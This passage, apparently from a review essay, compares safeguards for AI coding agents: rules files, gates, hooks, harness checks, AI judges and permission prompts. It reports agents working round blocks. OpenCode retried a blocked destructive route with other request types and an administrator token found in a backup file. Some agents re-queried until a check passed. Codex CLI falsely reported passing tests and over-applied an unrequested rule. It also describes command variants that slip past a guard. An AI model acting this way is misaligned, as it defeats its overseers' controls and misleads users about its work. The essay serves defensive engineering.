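The most important comparison is missing because the script ran the no-file and rules-file groups only with the gate, although Dhuri had planned to run them both with and without it. Since the gate kept forbidden requests from getting through in either group, the groups can be compared only by the number of runs with an attempt. There were 3 of 45 without the file and 2 of 45 with it, far too few to show whether the file made a difference. The gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests in those five runs. In the neutral-file group, which ran without a gate, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs.

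This error was itself a small silent failure. Entries in Dhuri's working log on three different days had described the script as matching the plan, and Dhuri found the error only 18 days after the runs, when reading the gate's logs. The results alone looked fine because someone who trusts rules files would expect zero crossings with one in place.

A second comparison, of bugs in the agents' code, also found nothing. Automatic checkers flagged 31 places, but all were false alarms, so there were no bugs for the file to prevent.

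Two other results suggest that the file does influence agents, but unevenly, whereas a gate treats a request the same way whichever agent sends it. Without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs. With it, no such token reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt. The file also told agents to require an idempotency key, a code that lets a server recognise a repeated request, for payments and similar calls. Codex CLI applied this requirement to routes the task had not mentioned, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Three other agents, including Google's Gemini CLI, read the same line, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

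*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Aliabadi, 2026) compares written rules and code more directly, though on a tiny scale. Aliabadi kept a ledger of 118 mistakes by three agent tools, nearly all from six weeks of work on a private collection of notes and scripts. Of these, 23 led to a written rule, 38 to code such as a hook or an automatic check, and 57 only to correcting the affected document. At least 39 of the mistakes recurred in some form. Aliabadi sorts the recurrences by type of mistake, not by type of fix, so the ledger can't show which fixes lasted.

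For five of the mistakes, Aliabadi restored the files to their state before the fix, then ran the task three times with the fix and three times without it. An agent adding a new skill left an outdated count elsewhere in all three runs without the automatic check, and in neither of the two finished runs with it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. A written rule about estimating how long a task takes made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated at least twofold in two of three runs both with and without the rule. On a newer model, one written rule was unnecessary, because the agent behaved correctly in all three runs without it.

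### When the agent reads the warning and carries on

A warning lamp for an office card reader is useful because a guard comes to check the door. With an AI agent, the warning often goes to the agent itself, which may continue its task instead of investigating.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies agents that get their data through an API, an interface that lets one program query another. Some APIs ignore a misspelt filter in a request and return a normal-looking answer to a different question. Of 15 public research APIs, 11 did this or something similar, and one count was 691 times too large.

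In the main experiment, agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The researchers made the catalogue ignore a condition, for example, and return the wrong number with a success code. The harness could detect this with two extra queries. Suppose the catalogue has 120 blood samples, 30 of them from 2024, and the API ignores the year:

```
working API:   30 (blood, 2024) +  90 (blood, not 2024)  =  120 (blood)
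broken API:   120 (blood, 2024) + 120 (blood, not 2024)  ≠  120 (blood)
```

The sum must come out right on any API that applies its filters, so a wrong sum proves that something has failed. The researchers then varied what the harness did with this proof. They used seven open models, which anyone can download, and three OpenAI models named GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. The table gives the share of wrong answers when the catalogue was faulty:

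| What the harness did | Open models | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warned it and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withheld the number | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

When warned, the open models stated lower confidence, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning, but they still gave the number. Sol did act on the warning, but its share of correct answers on tasks without a fault fell from 98.6% to 77.8%. Only withholding the number worked for every model. Dip and colleagues did not test warnings to people, so the old advice may still hold when the alert reaches the person who relies on the answer.

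Withholding an answer is a way of failing closed, and it prevents wrong answers without producing right ones. With a faulty catalogue, the open models gave no number in 95.8% of runs, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The check also misses faults that leave the sum intact. On six new kinds of fault that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

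On real APIs, refusing any filter name that wasn't on the API's published list worked as well as the full method. The researchers gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name for nine public APIs, and the open models answered wrongly 89.8% of the time. The full method reduced this to 21.3%, and the simpler check reduced it to 21.0%. The same remedy would have stopped Squid from treating "yes" as "off".

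Agents can also change data wrongly without any error message. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports tests on a simulated airline whose booking tool cancels any existing booking, even when the airline's written policy forbids it. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without an error. The researchers then added four gates, short programs that look up the booking and check the policy before the tool acts. The share of successful trials rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many trials gave nearly the same gain. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once.

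The gates added little in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden changes. It is therefore better to put the rule in the tool itself, if the team can change it. Most trials with GPT-4o-mini failed even with the gates, because preventing one wrong step doesn't finish the task.

If one of these gates crashes, it fails open and the harness records the error. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that a bug in a gate would not block legitimate actions, which is sensible in an experiment. A company that copied the design would have the same flaw as the file store's permission check, except that the error would be logged.

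### A list of what must hold

Maintenance planners list the functions that must work so they can schedule a test for each. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) contains such a list for agent harnesses. Each of its 30 items has a test and statements that must always be true. For example, every turn must end with exactly one recorded reason, and no new tool may start after a person presses Stop.

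Joshi applied the list to Crewroom, a harness Joshi built. Crewroom met 11 items and failed 14, and Joshi left 5 untested. No second rater checked this self-assessment. The list also came largely from failures in Crewroom itself, so the score can't show how other harnesses would do.

For 8 of the 14 failed items, the central statement had already passed a test, but another part of the item failed. In one case, the connection to the model closed without the usual signal that the reply was complete, and Crewroom displayed and stored the partial reply as a whole answer, so a user would have seen nothing unusual. Of the nine items about permissions, three held, four failed and two were untested. One of the failed items requires the harness to approve a shell command only if it can determine exactly what the command does.

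### Demands every day

The file store gets a forbidden request about once every two years. Aliabadi's guard, a hook for shell commands, blocked 13 deletions of whole folders and four forced overwrites of shared files in 25 days of one person's work. At that rate, it would block about 500 commands in two years. Some of the 17 blocked commands may have been harmless.

With so many demands, a monthly test is much too rare. A guard that broke at a random moment would miss about ten commands on average before the next test. The test should run at the start of every session and after every update, which is practical because trying one forbidden command takes less than a second. Frequent demands also strengthen the case for failing closed under the cost rule.

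The file store's manager could learn almost nothing from a month without incidents. A week without blocks from Aliabadi's guard would be more informative, because the chance of one is under 1% if the guard works and forbidden commands keep arriving at random at the same rate. A team could therefore set an alarm for such a week.

That alarm can't replace the test, because a week with no blocked commands may also mean the model has improved. Aliabadi replayed a situation in which an agent had once erased unsaved notes with a `git reset --hard` command. The newer model didn't try the command in any of six runs, so the guard had nothing to block.

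A control can also face few demands because another control acts before it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent with five layers of protection, from instructions in the prompt down to the user's own hooks. Bui designed the layers so that the failure of one doesn't disable the others. But if the instructions prevent nearly every dangerous command, the hooks will rarely receive one, and a broken hook may go unnoticed for months. Each layer needs its own test, with the layers above it switched off.

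### Another route

Unlike a failing disk, an agent with a task to finish may look for a way round a safeguard that blocks it. In one of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode sent seven requests to a blocked route that would have destroyed data. It tried four types of request and two credentials, one of them an administrator's token from a backup file.

Dip and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem in one variant of their harness, which accepted only numbers that had passed the check but left the failed number visible. Some agents kept sending new queries until one happened to pass, then reported that result. The share of wrong answers ranged from 0.5% to 24.8% across the open models and was about a third for the three OpenAI models.

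This matters most for controls that look for forbidden commands. Aliabadi's guard blocked `git reset --hard` but missed the same command with a folder name after `git`. If a guard recognises 90% of the ways to write a forbidden command and an agent tries seven ways at random, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

A test should try to produce the forbidden result by several routes, such as a shell command, a script and the agent's own file tools. The 1975 rule for defaults still applies. The control should list what the agent may do, because nobody can list every way of doing what is forbidden. Limiting repeated attempts also helps. Dip and colleagues' full method rejects an unchecked number twice, then stops and answers that the count cannot be determined.

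Most agents in these tests gave up. In all 30 runs where the gate protected the older address, the agent eventually stopped and reported the refusal. Claude Code and Codex CLI sent no forbidden request in any of their 60 runs behind the gate. But a company can't count on this behavior, because a different model may behave differently under the same settings.

### Controls with an error rate

Some controls on AI agents are language models that judge whether an action or a result is acceptable. Unlike a door lock, which either catches or doesn't, these models make mistakes even when they are working normally.

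Dip and colleagues gave a judge of this kind the results of the sum check. It flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of the runs without one. When the harness blocked whatever the judge flagged, 6.1% of answers were wrong. Without the results of the check, blocking on the judge's verdicts left 70.8% wrong, hardly better than no control. The judge still ran and delivered verdicts, so from the outside it looked the same as it did with the results.

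A single forbidden input is a poor test of an AI judge, because a judge that catches 82% of faults will miss it about one time in five, and one that now catches only 50% will still catch it half the time. With 50 known faults, the first judge should catch about 41 and the second about 25, a difference that random variation would rarely hide. The test should also include harmless cases, to count false alarms. The team should repeat the test whenever the model behind the judge changes, which can happen without any change to the team's settings.

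False alarms matter because most actions are harmless. Suppose the judge sees 1,000 results, 10 of them faulty, and has the error rates above:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty results | 10 | 8 |
| Sound results | 990 | 138 |

Only about one flag in 18 is right. If every flag stopped the agent, people would soon switch the judge off.

In the full method of Dip and colleagues, the response to a failed check therefore depends on how reliable the check is. If an exact check such as the sum fails, the method withholds the result. A check learned from examples may block a result only if its estimated false-alarm rate is 1% or less. The estimate is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of correct examples on which the check held, so a check needs at least 98 such examples. None of the learned checks had that many, so they could only warn.

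An ordinary program can also have a high error rate if it enforces the wrong rule. One of the four airline gates was right all 161 times it fired in an audit, and it accounted for almost all of the improvement. Another was right only 5% of the time, even though it always gave the same answer to the same input.

### Agents that write the controls

Agents also write permission checks, login pages and security fixes. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave security-related programming tasks to seven agent systems, all running GPT-4o-mini. They confirmed that 170 of the 1,030 usable results (16.5%) passed the available tests but still had a security flaw.

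| Type of failure | Share of the 170 |
|---|---|
| The agent left out a required protection | 48.2% |
| It introduced a new flaw | 30.6% |
| It added a protection that was too weak | 21.2% |

In one task, a program passed text from outside to the system's command line, so an attacker could run their own commands. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless text and passed, so anyone who had asked for the repair would have thought the vulnerability was fixed.

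GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the tasks were all about security, so 16.5% is not the rate to expect from current agents doing ordinary work. The researchers manually checked only the results that automatic tools had flagged, so they may have missed others. Some of the 170 are missing or weak controls, which become silent failures only when someone relies on them.

In some of these systems, a second agent reviewed the code, but in the confirmed cases its review did not stop the flaw. Similar flaws appeared in different systems, possibly because they all used the same model. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code will miss the same flaws.

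An agent's own tests can also pass when its code is wrong. In 11 of its 36 steps with Dhuri's rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and its tests had passed, but more than half of the hidden tests failed. Its tests relied on the same reading of the task as its code. Tests for code that protects something should come from a person or a different model, and they should include what an attacker would send. A team that requires only passing tests before release should also require a security scan and a human review for any change to a control.

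### Prompts that people learn to approve

Strict controls often mean more prompts, and people who get many prompts may learn to approve them without reading. Aliabadi, citing an Anthropic blog post, says users approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one request in 100 were harmful, a perfectly attentive person would approve 99%. To judge attention, we would need to know how many harmful requests people approve. But the studies of pilots and plant operators make the worry plausible, and so does the arithmetic of false alarms, since someone who has seen 17 pointless prompts will probably not study the eighteenth.

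A strict guard can also block harmless work. Aliabadi's guard blocked an edit because the accompanying note quoted a forbidden command, and the same error happened again weeks later. A user who is repeatedly blocked this way has a good reason to turn the guard off.

This objection applies more strongly to controls that ask a person for approval than to controls that decide automatically. The airline gates never prompted anyone. When they refused an action, they returned the reason to the agent, which could then look for a permitted solution. Similarly, most commands can run inside a sandbox without a prompt. A team could use outright refusals where an exact check applies, allow actions it can easily undo, and keep prompts for the few that remain, such as publishing a package. None of the studies measured whether people read prompts more carefully when they get fewer of them.

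### The lessons compared

| Older lesson | With AI agents | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce a rule in code | Holds | Most written rules have no ready-made control, so someone has to build one |
| Refuse settings you don't recognise | Holds | The same applies to the requests agents send to APIs |
| List what is allowed, not what is forbidden | Holds, and matters more | Agents may try several routes, so limit the number of attempts |
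| Write down what must hold and test it | Probably holds | The evidence is one self-assessment |
| Make failures loud | Fails with most models if only the agent gets the warning | Withhold the result and tell a person |
| Test at regular intervals | Needs changing | Test in every session, and watch for a lack of blocks |
| Send one forbidden input | Needs changing | Try several routes, and use many known cases for a model that judges |
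| Have a second reviewer | Needs changing | Use a person or a different model |
| Ask a person when in doubt | Needs changing | Keep prompts rare |
| Add a rule after every incident | Needs changing | Replay the incident without the rule when the model changes |
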